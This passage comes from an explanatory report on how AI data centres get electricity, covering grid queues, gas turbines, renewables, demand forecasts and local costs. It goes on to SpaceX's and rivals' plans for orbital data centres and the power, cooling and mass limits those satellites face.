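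Such agreements are still new, and Kahrl and Frick ask whether customers want them. Power plants mostly don't, since 87% of the capacity in their queue has applied for the slower, guaranteed kind of connection. But power plants have a reason that data centres don't: without guaranteed service, they lose the payments they would get for being available at peak times. Interruptions are a problem for data centres because their customers may need answers on the hottest afternoon of the year, and because pausing part of a training cluster can stop the whole run. Batteries or generators at the site could keep the chips running while the site draws less from the grid. Even then, 76 gigawatts of spare capacity across the country would not help a site whose local line is full.

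### Gas turbines at the site

xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best-known example of a developer that didn't wait. When it opened in 2024 it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. The plan was to switch to grid power once the transmission upgrades were complete and keep the turbines for emergencies. With turbines, xAI could bring the first 140 megawatts into operation in 122 days.

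A gas turbine ordered now takes about five years to arrive, so xAI must have found machines that were already available. Few developers can do the same at the same time. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster way for data centres in general to get power.

The turbines that let xAI build quickly reportedly lacked pollution controls. In a 2025 analysis for TIME, University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Gas turbines, like diesel generators, need an air-quality permit, according to Epoch AI, so a regulator can delay a project even if its turbines are ready. Building far from homes or using cleaner turbines would reduce the problem, but would also narrow the choice of sites or machines.

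A data centre that runs on on-site gas without a grid connection also needs spare generating capacity, so that it can keep running when a generator fails or needs maintenance. The IEA estimates that developers must install 30% to 70% more capacity than the site demands, so a data centre that draws 1 gigawatt needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. Developers can instead use large reciprocating engines, the type of engine used in lorries and ships. These come in smaller units than turbines, so a site needs less spare capacity to cover the loss of one.

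An AI data centre's power demand can change by half the site's capacity within a second, because the chips in a training cluster calculate in step and then pause together to exchange data. Swings of that size strain a gas plant and can damage equipment. Operators smooth them with capacitors, which absorb or release power within milliseconds, and with lithium-ion batteries for longer swings. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

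These difficulties help to explain why work has not begun on most of the proposed plants. The IEA counts more than 100 gigawatts of planned gas plants at data centres, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the American projects. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, gives lower figures of 70 gigawatts proposed and 5.6 under construction. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, which is substantial but far less than developers have announced.

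OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses both grid power and its own gas turbines. Epoch AI's satellite images show substations and turbines beside the buildings. The full campus should draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak, more than 1% of the record demand on the Texas grid. About 300 megawatts was in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and by late November the site had 824 megawatts of IT power. Before construction was complete, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that the campus would take around two years to build, so the grid and the turbines seem to have delayed it by months at most.

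Most developers still want a grid connection eventually, because grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable. Grid operators worry about data centres that claim to be independent of the grid. If such a site's own generator fails, it may suddenly need a gigawatt from the grid, so engineers still have to study it. Sudden drops in demand also cause problems. In Virginia, brief grid disturbances have made data centres switch to backup supplies at the same time, leaving power plants supplying electricity that nobody was using.

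### Solar, storage and nuclear power

Solar farms avoid the wait for turbines, but most battery systems run down after a few hours. The one-gigawatt site in the cost table draws 0.8 gigawatts on average, so it would need about 11 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through 14 hours of darkness, and more after a cloudy day. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of a data centre's use hour by hour at a reasonable price. Covering the rest the same way costs more because the extra equipment would be idle most of the time, so in practice the grid or a gas plant supplies it.

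Technology companies buy a lot of renewable power through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts with the owner of a wind or solar farm. Data centre companies signed agreements for more than 40 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours). But the farm may be in another region and may not produce power when the data centre needs it. The contract can help pay for new generation, but it doesn't give the data centre a grid connection.

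Nuclear plants run day and night, which suits data centres. Amazon has agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Buying from an existing plant is quick to arrange, but it adds nothing to the total supply, so other customers have to find their electricity elsewhere. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, which will add 835 megawatts to the supply, probably from 2027. That is roughly the average demand of one gigawatt of IT power.

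New reactors will come too late for the present build-out. Data centre companies' agreements with developers of small modular reactors, which would be assembled largely from standard factory-made parts, grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts during 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes these agreements as conditional, and the agency expects the first plants around 2030. A few companies hope to avoid the grid by putting data centres in orbit.

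### Why the demand forecasts disagree

Forecasts of data centre electricity demand differ so much that they can support almost any view of the problem. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives the agency's central global forecast. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* gives a range for the United States from a study backed by the Department of Energy. Anthropic made its own forecast in 2025, and Fortune cites NERC, which monitors the reliability of North American grids.

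| Forecaster | What it covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, world | 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 950 in 2030 |
| IEA | AI-focused data centres, world | About 465 terawatt-hours in 2030 |
| Department of Energy study | All data centres, United States | 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, 325–580 in 2028 |
| Anthropic | AI, United States | At least 50 gigawatts by 2028 |
| Ostrovsky | AI data centres, United States | Could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 |
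| PJM | Adjustment for large customers, PJM region | 39 gigawatts by 2030, 87 by 2040 |
| NERC | Growth in summer peak, all uses, North America | More than 224 gigawatts in ten years |

Some of the disagreement comes from the different units. The IEA's 465 terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centres averages 53 gigawatts over a year. If the data centres run at 71% of capacity, they would need about 75 gigawatts of capacity. That is still well below Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts, which is for the United States alone.

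The rest of the gap comes from differences in method. The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, so shortages of chips and memory lower its forecast. Ostrovsky extends recent trends in demand but assumes slower growth. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and if that doubled every year it would pass 100 gigawatts before the end of 2027.

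Utilities and grid operators mostly base their demand forecasts on connection requests, which include duplicates. In an industry survey of 24 utilities, ten counted requests in full, eight reduced them and six left them out. Those that reduce them typically allow for projects that may never open, delays, buildings that fill slowly and customers who request more power than they use. Suppose a developer requests 1,000 megawatts, the project has a 50% chance of opening and such customers use 70% of what they request. A utility that counts requests in full would forecast 1,000 megawatts, while one that corrects for both factors would forecast 350.

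Even after corrections of this kind, PJM expects large customers to add 39 gigawatts of demand by 2030 to a system that peaks at 154 gigawatts. It also checks for duplicate requests, but one grid operator cannot easily see what a developer has filed with another. Investor-owned utilities have a reason to accept high forecasts because they earn a return on what they build, but a regulator may refuse to let them charge customers for a power line that nobody needs.

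Britain has the same problem. The IET, a British engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Such totals are good evidence that the queue is crowded, but they are a poor guide to how much electricity data centres will use.

### Local opposition and electricity bills

A project with chips, money and a grid connection can still fail if local residents oppose it. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would be roughly 2.6 gigawatts of IT power. But some of these projects were only delayed, and a developer that loses one site may build at another, so the lasting loss of computing power was probably much smaller.

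A ban in one town mostly moves a project nearby, but bans across the few regions with spare grid capacity would do far more damage to the build-out, because developers depend on being able to go elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has only recently invited applications for another 200 megawatts. In the United States, plaintiffs are now challenging moratoria on data centres as unconstitutional.

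Much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity bills, and the evidence on whether data centres raise them is mixed. A new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, or raise them if the utility has to build new lines and power plants. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Ostrovsky cites, found that American states with growing demand tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa have some of the highest concentrations of data centres, and prices there often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

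More recent evidence from PJM is less reassuring. Wholesale prices in its region were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available for the demand it forecasts, so a forecast that includes many speculative data centres can raise bills before any of them open. The cost of PJM's annual auction for this capacity jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025.

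Texas also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose only in line with the national average. ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, uses regional differences like these to argue that data centres don't inevitably raise household bills. The comparison is fairly persuasive, but households in PJM's region still pay the higher price.

Regulators have started to move the costs onto the data centres. East Kentucky Power Cooperative makes large customers pay all the costs they cause. Other utilities ask for payments in advance, exit fees or minimum monthly charges, so other customers don't pay for a substation if the data centre never opens. Developers can easily afford such terms when electricity is 7% of their yearly costs. Higher deposits would also discourage speculative requests and shorten the queue.

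### Does power set the pace?

Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably generate enough electricity for its data centres. American generation hasn't grown for decades, but until recently demand hadn't either, and inflation-adjusted prices have been roughly flat since the early 2000s. In Ostrovsky's view, the country stopped building power plants because it didn't need them, and companies that can afford the chips can also pay for gas turbines, solar farms or flexible grid connections. Other researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

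The cost table supports half of this argument by showing that price won't stop developers. But paying more won't make a turbine arrive next year. With a five-year wait, a turbine ordered today will arrive around the end of 2031. Until manufacturers expand, AI companies can get more turbines mainly by outbidding other buyers. They are already doing so on a large scale. On-site plants for American data centres make up more than a third of the gas-fired capacity planned or under construction worldwide.

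Grid operators report shortages of generation as well as slow paperwork. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand, and ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028. Both warnings depend on demand forecasts that may be too high. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have said that electricity limits AI, but they would benefit if governments made it easier to build power plants.

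If electricity were scarcer than chips, chips would pile up in warehouses and developers would stop competing for more of them. Several million H100e were not yet running at the end of 2025, but ordinary installation time is enough to account for that. Demand for chips also remains strong. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to three weeks'. Buyers would not pay that much for memory if they couldn't power the machines that use it.

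Memory production also limits how much power AI can use. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling and other overheads, each year's servers would need 30 to 35 gigawatts of supply worldwide. If data centres could use most of the 76 gigawatts that flexible connections might free in the United States, that power would cover more than two years of this growth. A third of it would cover much of one year's growth.

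Through 2027, a shortage of power is more likely to delay particular sites and affect where developers build than to slow the whole industry. Power is most likely to become the binding constraint between 2028 and 2030, if it does at all. New memory factories take about two years to build and turbines about five, so the supply of chips could start to grow faster before the supply of electricity does. The IEA expects the physical constraints to ease after 2030. Until then, the outcome will depend heavily on the turbines, transformers and transmission lines that companies have already ordered.

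## What have companies proposed to build in orbit, and what has flown?

An orbital data centre is a group of satellites that carry AI chips, run them on solar power and send the results to Earth. It needs no land, gas turbines or grid connection. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, conditionally authorised SpaceX to operate up to a million such satellites. The best-known test satellites so far, from Google and the start-up Starcloud, run one AI chip at a time.

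### SpaceX's application and Musk's claims

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, for permission to operate data centres in orbit. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would fly at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres and pass data by laser to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines and the bond that backs them.

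Three days later SpaceX took over xAI, which Elon Musk also controlled. The combined company was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. Musk explained the merger in a memo on SpaceX's website and made further predictions over the following months.

| When Musk made the claim | Claim | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2026 | Launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing power per ton, would add 100 GW a year | None |
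| February 2, 2026 | The lowest-cost AI compute will be in space "within 2 to 3 years" | February 2028 to February 2029 |
| February 2026 | SpaceX will launch and operate more AI in space each year than the cumulative total on Earth, at least "a few hundred gigawatts per year" | About February 2031 |
| August 2026 | SpaceX will begin launching its AI1 satellites | 2027 |

The first claim is in Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers*. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, rybosworld, quoted the second to dispute it. SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go* quotes the third from a podcast interview, and the fourth is from Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026).

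SpaceX was more cautious with investors. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it expected to start deploying satellites "as early as 2028". Musk's February estimate would then come true only if orbit became the cheapest place for AI computing within about a year of the first launches. SpaceX keeps 100 GW a year as a goal in the prospectus, but warns that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine" (quoted by R&D World) and that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability" (quoted by Reuters). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that SpaceX doubts its own plan, but they leave investors with little recourse if Musk's dates slip.

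The plan calls for launching a million tons a year, but by March 2026 SpaceX had carried only about 7,400 tonnes to orbit in total, less than 1% of that amount. Its new rocket, Starship, should carry 100 tonnes per flight, so the plan needs about 10,000 flights a year. SpaceX's record for all its rockets is 165 orbital flights in a year, set in 2025 (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Musk's target is 30 Starship launches a day by 2030.

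### The AI1 satellite

SpaceX unveiled AI1, its first design for an orbital data centre, on June 8, 2026, a few days before its shares began trading. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) describes it as essentially one server rack in orbit, surrounded by solar panels, radiators and propulsion. The satellite is 20 metres tall, with a wingspan of 70 metres.

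The chips on each satellite would draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. SpaceX's project page, *Starmind*, lists 70 kW per ton for the whole vehicle, which implies a mass of about 2.1 tons if the ratio refers to peak power. That ratio is 30% below the 100 kW per ton in Musk's memo. At 70 kW per ton, a million tons of AI1 satellites would add 70 GW, and adding 100 GW would take more than 14,000 Starship flights.

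SpaceX had enlarged the design by August, according to company figures reported by Engadget. The solar panels generate 210 kW and supply an average of up to 175 kW for computing. The radiators had grown from about 1,200 square feet to 1,700, roughly in proportion to the average computing power.

SpaceX intends AI1 mainly for inference. Each satellite would hold 72 GPUs with fast links between them, but the satellites would orbit too far apart to share processing effectively, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). A million satellites would therefore not work as one large training cluster.

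The first satellites will use Nvidia chips. On December 1, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a server it designed with SpaceX for use in orbit. It has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, as many as a Vera Rubin rack on the ground, but about a third of the mass and volume. Nvidia expects the first to reach orbit in 2027. SpaceX wants to switch later to radiation-hardened chips from Terafab, a chip factory it is developing with Tesla and Intel.

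### What the FCC authorised

SpaceX now calls the system Starmind. The FCC's authorisation covers the satellites' radio links, which SpaceX will use to track and command them when the lasers are unavailable. According to tradingcenter.it's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center* (2026), an Italian account of the order, the FCC distinguished regulating radio, which is its job, from judging whether orbital data centres make economic sense.

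The FCC's authorisation requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) notes that the authorisation lapses if SpaceX misses these deadlines. The schedule gives SpaceX six more years than it says it needs for the first satellite, then only two years to get from one to 100,000. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has just over 11,000.

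The biggest gap in the authorisation is that the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. To fly satellites higher, SpaceX must first submit a final plan and apply to modify the authorisation. SpaceX's documents place 998,240 satellites at between 686 and 1,002 kilometres, according to *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a Russian news report. Unless SpaceX moves them lower, almost the entire constellation still needs another approval. AI1's stated altitude is 600 kilometres, so the existing approval may cover the first satellites.

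The FCC also put off a decision on how SpaceX may dispose of old satellites. Starlink satellites mostly burn up in the atmosphere, but SpaceX wants the option of parking some of the new ones in unused orbits around the Earth or sending them into orbit around the Sun. It submitted collision tests to show that its light, flexible solar panels would produce little debris, but the FCC wanted more evidence.

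Mathur reported in *Data centres in space* that Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, had argued that SpaceX's deployment could take centuries. The FCC rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite subsidiary, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. Astronomers worry that the satellites would be brighter than Starlink's and that their waste heat would interfere with infrared telescopes. The society later complained that the licence does not formally require SpaceX to coordinate with astronomers, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The FCC considered SpaceX's voluntary commitment to coordinate sufficient.

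### A million satellites in H100-equivalents

At 150 kW each, 100,000 satellites would carry 15 GW of computing equipment and a million would carry 150 GW. The number of H100e depends on the chips. A satellite with 72 GB200s would draw about 150 kW and count as 182 H100e. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX and NVIDI Unveil Kyber Galaxy* reports that Nvidia gives a 4-bit rate of up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for each Kyber Galaxy satellite. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the 8-bit rate is between a third and a half of the 4-bit rate. If the same is true of Rubin, each Kyber Galaxy satellite would count as roughly 610 to 910 H100e.

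| FCC deadline (November) | Satellites | Peak computing power draw | H100e with GB200s | H100e with Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 150 kW | 182 | 610–910 |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 15 GW | 18 million | 61–91 million |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 75 GW | 91 million | 300–450 million |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 150 GW | 182 million | 610–910 million |

For comparison, chip makers should have sold around 50 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2026. The first 100,000 satellites would have about as much electrical power as the 99 data centres in Epoch AI's database combined, or 12 times as much as Colossus 2.

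But those satellites are not due until 2035, so comparing them with today's data centres overstates their importance. Gigawatts are a fairer measure than H100e for a date so far off, because chips on the ground will also have improved. If American AI data centres reach 100 GW by 2030, which Ostrovsky thought possible, SpaceX could meet its 2035 deadline exactly and have only 15% of the capacity those data centres had five years earlier. Even the full million satellites would have less capacity than the "few hundred gigawatts" that Musk expects SpaceX to launch every year from about 2031.

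The satellites would also compete with data centres on the ground for chips. The first 100,000 would need 7.2 million GPUs, more than Nvidia's expected output of AI chips in 2026. Computing in orbit could avoid the wait for electricity, but not the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. SpaceX lists AI chips among the limits it has to overcome, and hopes that Terafab will eventually make enough for a terawatt of computing hardware a year.

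### Rival plans and the first tests

**Starcloud**, an American start-up, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 in November 2025. The Next Web reported that in December Starcloud became the first company to run a large language model in orbit, Google's Gemma, and the first to train one there. The training run must have been tiny, since the satellite had only one chip, but the test showed that a standard data centre GPU could do both in orbit for at least a short time. Starcloud planned a 200 kW satellite for October 2026. As of December 1, Wall still described what the company had launched as a pathfinder.

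In November 2025, **Google** announced Project Suncatcher, a research project aimed at the 2030s. Its long-term design is a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a radius of one kilometre, close enough to share large jobs over fast laser links. Google built the first test satellite with the satellite company Planet Labs, and it launched on October 1, 2026, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*.

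The satellite carries four TPUs, but its solar panels produce only about 1 kW, enough to run one of them for about 20 minutes at a time. After three weeks of checks, engineers sent up a prompt asking Gemma 4 for a haiku about space, and received one as the satellite passed over Svalbard. They then tried limericks and questions about the state of the satellite's systems. These tests showed that the chip works after launch. Tests of heat and radiation come next. Before launch, Google had used a proton beam to give its chips a dose equivalent to five years of radiation in orbit. It concluded that flipped bits should have little effect on inference but could be more of a problem for training. It plans to launch two satellites in 2027 and test the laser link between them, the part of the design that sets Suncatcher apart.

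Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has proposed 51,600 satellites, about a twentieth as many as SpaceX. In November the FCC said it was still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centres. Cowboy Space, another American company, is developing a rocket whose upper stage would stay in orbit and serve as the data centre.

In May 2025 two Chinese organisations, the company ADA Space and the state-backed research institute Zhejiang Lab, launched 12 satellites that process data on board, the first of a planned 2,800. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has cited China's orbital data centre industry as a reason for the United States to compete.

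These tests are still far smaller than the planned systems. Google's satellite generates less than 1% of the power of one AI1, and SpaceX would need about 15 million times as much to meet its 2035 deadline. No company has yet flown anything close to a full server rack, so even the first AI1 would be a large step up from the tests. Testing a single chip cannot show whether satellites of that size can be cooled and connected.

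### Who gains, and who has ordered

SpaceX would gain even if orbital computing proved only moderately useful. It has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, and launching a million satellites would give Starship far more work than its current customers could. The idea also helped SpaceX sell its shares. The company sought about $75 billion from investors at a valuation of around $1.75 trillion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for valuing companies, estimated that it was worth over $500 billion less. SpaceWar attributes the whole gap to orbital computing, but investors could also have been more optimistic than Damodaran about Starlink or Grok.

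Other backers also have a financial interest in orbital data centres. Nvidia would sell the chips. Starcloud had raised $170 million by March 2026, at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Alphabet owns a significant stake in SpaceX, so it could profit from orbital data centres even if Google's Suncatcher failed. Blue Origin, like SpaceX, would create demand for its own rockets.

SpaceX has a customer in its own AI division, but no other frontier AI developer is publicly known to have made a binding commitment to buy computing power in orbit. All the computing power that Anthropic and Google currently rent from SpaceX is on the ground.

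SpaceX is still investing heavily on the ground. In November Bloomberg reported that the company plans a data centre and gas-fired power facility at Starbase, its launch site in Texas, with about $24 billion for the first phases. A permit application lists 4.3 GW of fuel cells for the site. Matching that capacity would take almost 29,000 AI1 satellites at peak power.

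## Can satellites power, cool and connect AI chips?

A satellite of the size SpaceX plans could probably power and cool a rack of AI chips and run inference on them. It would be much harder to make the satellite as light as Musk promises, or to train a frontier model across thousands of satellites.

### Power

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square metre that faces the Sun. AI1's panels turn 250 of those watts into electricity, according to Quartz, an efficiency of about 18%. At that efficiency, the 150 kW array that SpaceX showed in June would cover 600 square metres, and the later 210 kW array would cover 840.

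A satellite in an ordinary low orbit passes through the Earth's shadow on every lap and can spend 36 of every 95 minutes in the dark. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this by following the line between day and night. To stay on that line all year, the orbit has to turn as the Earth travels around the Sun. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns it at the right rate if the satellite flies at the right altitude and angle. Engadget reports that AI1 would be in sunlight 98% of the time. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a paper for Google's Project Suncatcher, estimates that a panel in such an orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground.

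Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, worked out the panel area needed for 1 megawatt of computing equipment:

1,000,000 watts × 1.25 × 1.058 ÷ (300 × 0.92 × 0.85) ≈ 5,640 square metres

The satellite has to generate 1.25 watts for each watt of computing, because pumps, lasers and steering also use power. It needs another 5.8% to cover short spells in shadow. Each square metre of new panel yields 300 watts, of which 92% gets through the converters and wiring, and wear reduces the output to 85% by the end of the satellite's life. A megawatt of computing therefore needs about 5,600 square metres of panel, or four-fifths of a football pitch. AI1's first array has 5,000 square metres per megawatt of average computing power, so SpaceX and Turyshev broadly agree on the area.

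The factor of 1.25 corresponds to power usage effectiveness (PUE) on the ground, which averages 1.09 at Google's data centres. SpaceX says its satellites will cut the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude, but Google's data centres already have little overhead to cut.

Only three of Starmind's six orbital bands are sun-synchronous, according to Hindustan Times' *The out-of-this-world plan to run AI from orbit*. By Turyshev's equations, a satellite in an ordinary orbit at 550 kilometres could need 57% more panel area. It would also need 6 to 15 kilograms of batteries per kilowatt of computing, if they store 200 watt-hours per kilogram. The batteries would charge and discharge about 5,500 times a year, and the higher figure applies if the operator uses only 30% of their capacity to make them last.

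### Cooling

Air or water carries heat away from a server on Earth. A satellite has neither around it and can only lose heat as infrared radiation. In The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?*, the astrophysicist Adam Becker compares the vacuum to a thermos flask and warns of "basic physical limits" on shedding heat. The limits are real, but a thermos works partly because its silvered walls give off very little infrared, while engineers coat a radiator to give off as much as possible. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

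P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the heat radiated in watts, A is the area of the surface in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's heat that the surface gives off at the same temperature, and is around 0.9 for a good coating. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a radiator that is 10% hotter in kelvins gives off 46% more heat.

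TechSpot gives AI1's June design up to 110 square metres of radiator, and its chips would draw 150 kW at peak. If both faces of the radiator emit heat, the total surface is 220 square metres, and

T⁴ = 150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220),

which gives 340 kelvins, or 67 °C. If the 110 square metres already counted both faces, the radiator would need to reach 131 °C, far too hot for the chips, so the figure almost certainly describes one face.

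SpaceX's later design has 160 square metres of radiator for a peak of 250 kW. Combining that peak with the older design's smaller radiator would give a misleading calculated radiator temperature of 113 °C.

A radiator also absorbs heat from outside. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, calculate that infrared from the Earth adds about 34 watts per square metre to a panel that faces away from the Sun at 600 kilometres. Turyshev allows 150 watts per square metre for everything, including sunlight and its reflection from the Earth. The radiator then has to emit this heat as well as the chips' own:

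| Heat from the chips | Radiator (one face) | No outside heat | 34 W/m² absorbed | 150 W/m² absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kW (June design, peak) | 110 m² | 67 °C | 71 °C | 84 °C |
| 175 kW (later design, average) | 160 m² | 49 °C | 53 °C | 69 °C |
| 250 kW (later design, peak) | 160 m² | 79 °C | 82 °C | 94 °C |

These temperatures are slightly too low because they leave out the heat from pumps and other equipment. Turyshev also assumes that the satellite's structure blocks 15% of the radiator's view of space, which would raise the last figure in the table from 94 °C to 110 °C.

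The chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow towards it. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's Rubin chips can run at full speed with coolant at up to about 60 °C, at which point the silicon reaches its limit of roughly 105 °C. At average load, the later design can keep the chips within that limit if engineers keep sunlight off the radiator. At peak load, they would need to find a way to reduce the temperature difference between chip and radiator. The peaks would have to be short anyway, because 250 kW is more than the solar array produces and batteries would have to supply the rest.

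SpaceX may want to run the chips harder than this. According to Naked Science's Russian report *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите*, a company vice president said in October that each satellite would have 250 kW, which the report takes as the average. Each satellite would then need about 230 square metres of radiator to stay as cool as the later design at average load. Musk has also named 97 °C as a target operating temperature. A hotter radiator can be smaller, but chips waste more power as they heat up. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that raising the coolant from 35 °C to 60 °C would increase the energy per token by about a third, though they extrapolated this from one published operating point.

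The International Space Station's radiators run at lower temperatures and need 422 square metres to shed 70 kW, according to Tom's Hardware. AI1's radiator would have to shed about eight times as much heat per square metre. Much of the difference comes from temperature. A surface at 0 °C emits only about 40% as much heat as one at 67 °C, and heat absorbed from the Earth and the Sun offsets a larger share of it.

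Leaks are harder to solve. Small meteoroids and debris can puncture a liquid radiator, and the risk grows with its area. If a radiator has a 90% chance of lasting five years without a puncture, one ten times as large has only a 35% chance. SpaceX plans spare pumping loops and shielding, according to Notebookcheck. Turyshev recommends dividing a large radiator into sections that can be shut off separately, but the valves and extra pipes add weight.

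### Mass

Engineers compare designs by specific mass, the kilograms of satellite needed for each kilowatt of computing power. Musk's figure of 100 kW per ton is 10 kg per kW, and SpaceX's figure for AI1, 70 kW per ton, is about 14 kg per kW. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg per kW. At that specific mass, a million tons of satellites would carry 17 to 29 GW of computing power instead of Musk's 100 GW.

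Gaalema and colleagues get below even Musk's figure with a design that combines solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel. Breaking down the two estimates shows where they differ:

| Kilograms per kilowatt of computing | Turyshev | Gaalema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 | 1.4 |
| Radiators | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Chips, structure, propulsion and the rest | 5–30 | 1.0 |
| Total | 34–59 | 8.9 |

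Turyshev assumes that each kilogram of solar array generates 100 watts. The arrays on existing spacecraft generate between 30 and 165 watts per kilogram. Even at 165, the panels alone would weigh 10.3 kg per kW, so no complete satellite could reach Musk's figure of 10 kg per kW. If panels generated 500 watts per kilogram and radiators weighed 2 kilograms per square metre instead of Turyshev's 5, the two together would weigh 8.4 kg per kW. That would leave 1.6 kg per kW for everything else, for which Turyshev allows at least 5.

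Turyshev seems too pessimistic about what SpaceX can build, judging by the company's Starlink satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Starlink V2 mini at 575 kg and estimate from the size of its panels that it generates about 28 kW, so the whole satellite weighs 21 kg per kW of solar power. AI1 can leave out Starlink's large antennas, but it has to carry a server rack and much larger radiators.

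Part of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of power. SpaceX's 70 kW per ton probably refers to peak power, while Turyshev counts the power a satellite can still deliver continuously at the end of its life. AI1 comes to 18 kg per kW when measured by its average load of 120 kW. Naked Science reports that the authorised maximum is 4 tons per satellite, which would be 16 kg per kW at 250 kW. A figure in the high teens looks achievable for a company with SpaceX's experience, but 10 kg per kW would need new kinds of solar panel and radiator.

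The proposed combined panel is about 1.7 metres square and 6.4 millimetres thick, with solar cells on the front and a radiator on the back. Between them is a vapour chamber, a flat sealed container with a little water inside. The chips heat the water until it evaporates, and the vapour spreads out and condenses against the cool back plate. A wick then draws the liquid back to the chips, without pumps. The radiator also supports the solar cells, so they need no separate frame. A radiator this large can run at about 35 °C and keep the chips near 40 °C. About 16,000 panels would roll up inside one Starship and unroll into a strip 20 metres wide and 2.2 kilometres long, with 16 MW of computing power.

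Every important part would have to be custom-made, including the chips and the thin perovskite-silicon solar cells. The chips, memory, wiring and shielding for each kilowatt would together weigh only about 0.6 kg. The design shows that 9 kg per kW is physically possible, but nobody has built a panel like this, and real spacecraft tend to gain weight during development.

### Radiation

In orbit, fast particles from the Sun and deep space strike the chips and slowly damage their insulating layers. A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 in memory or during a calculation.

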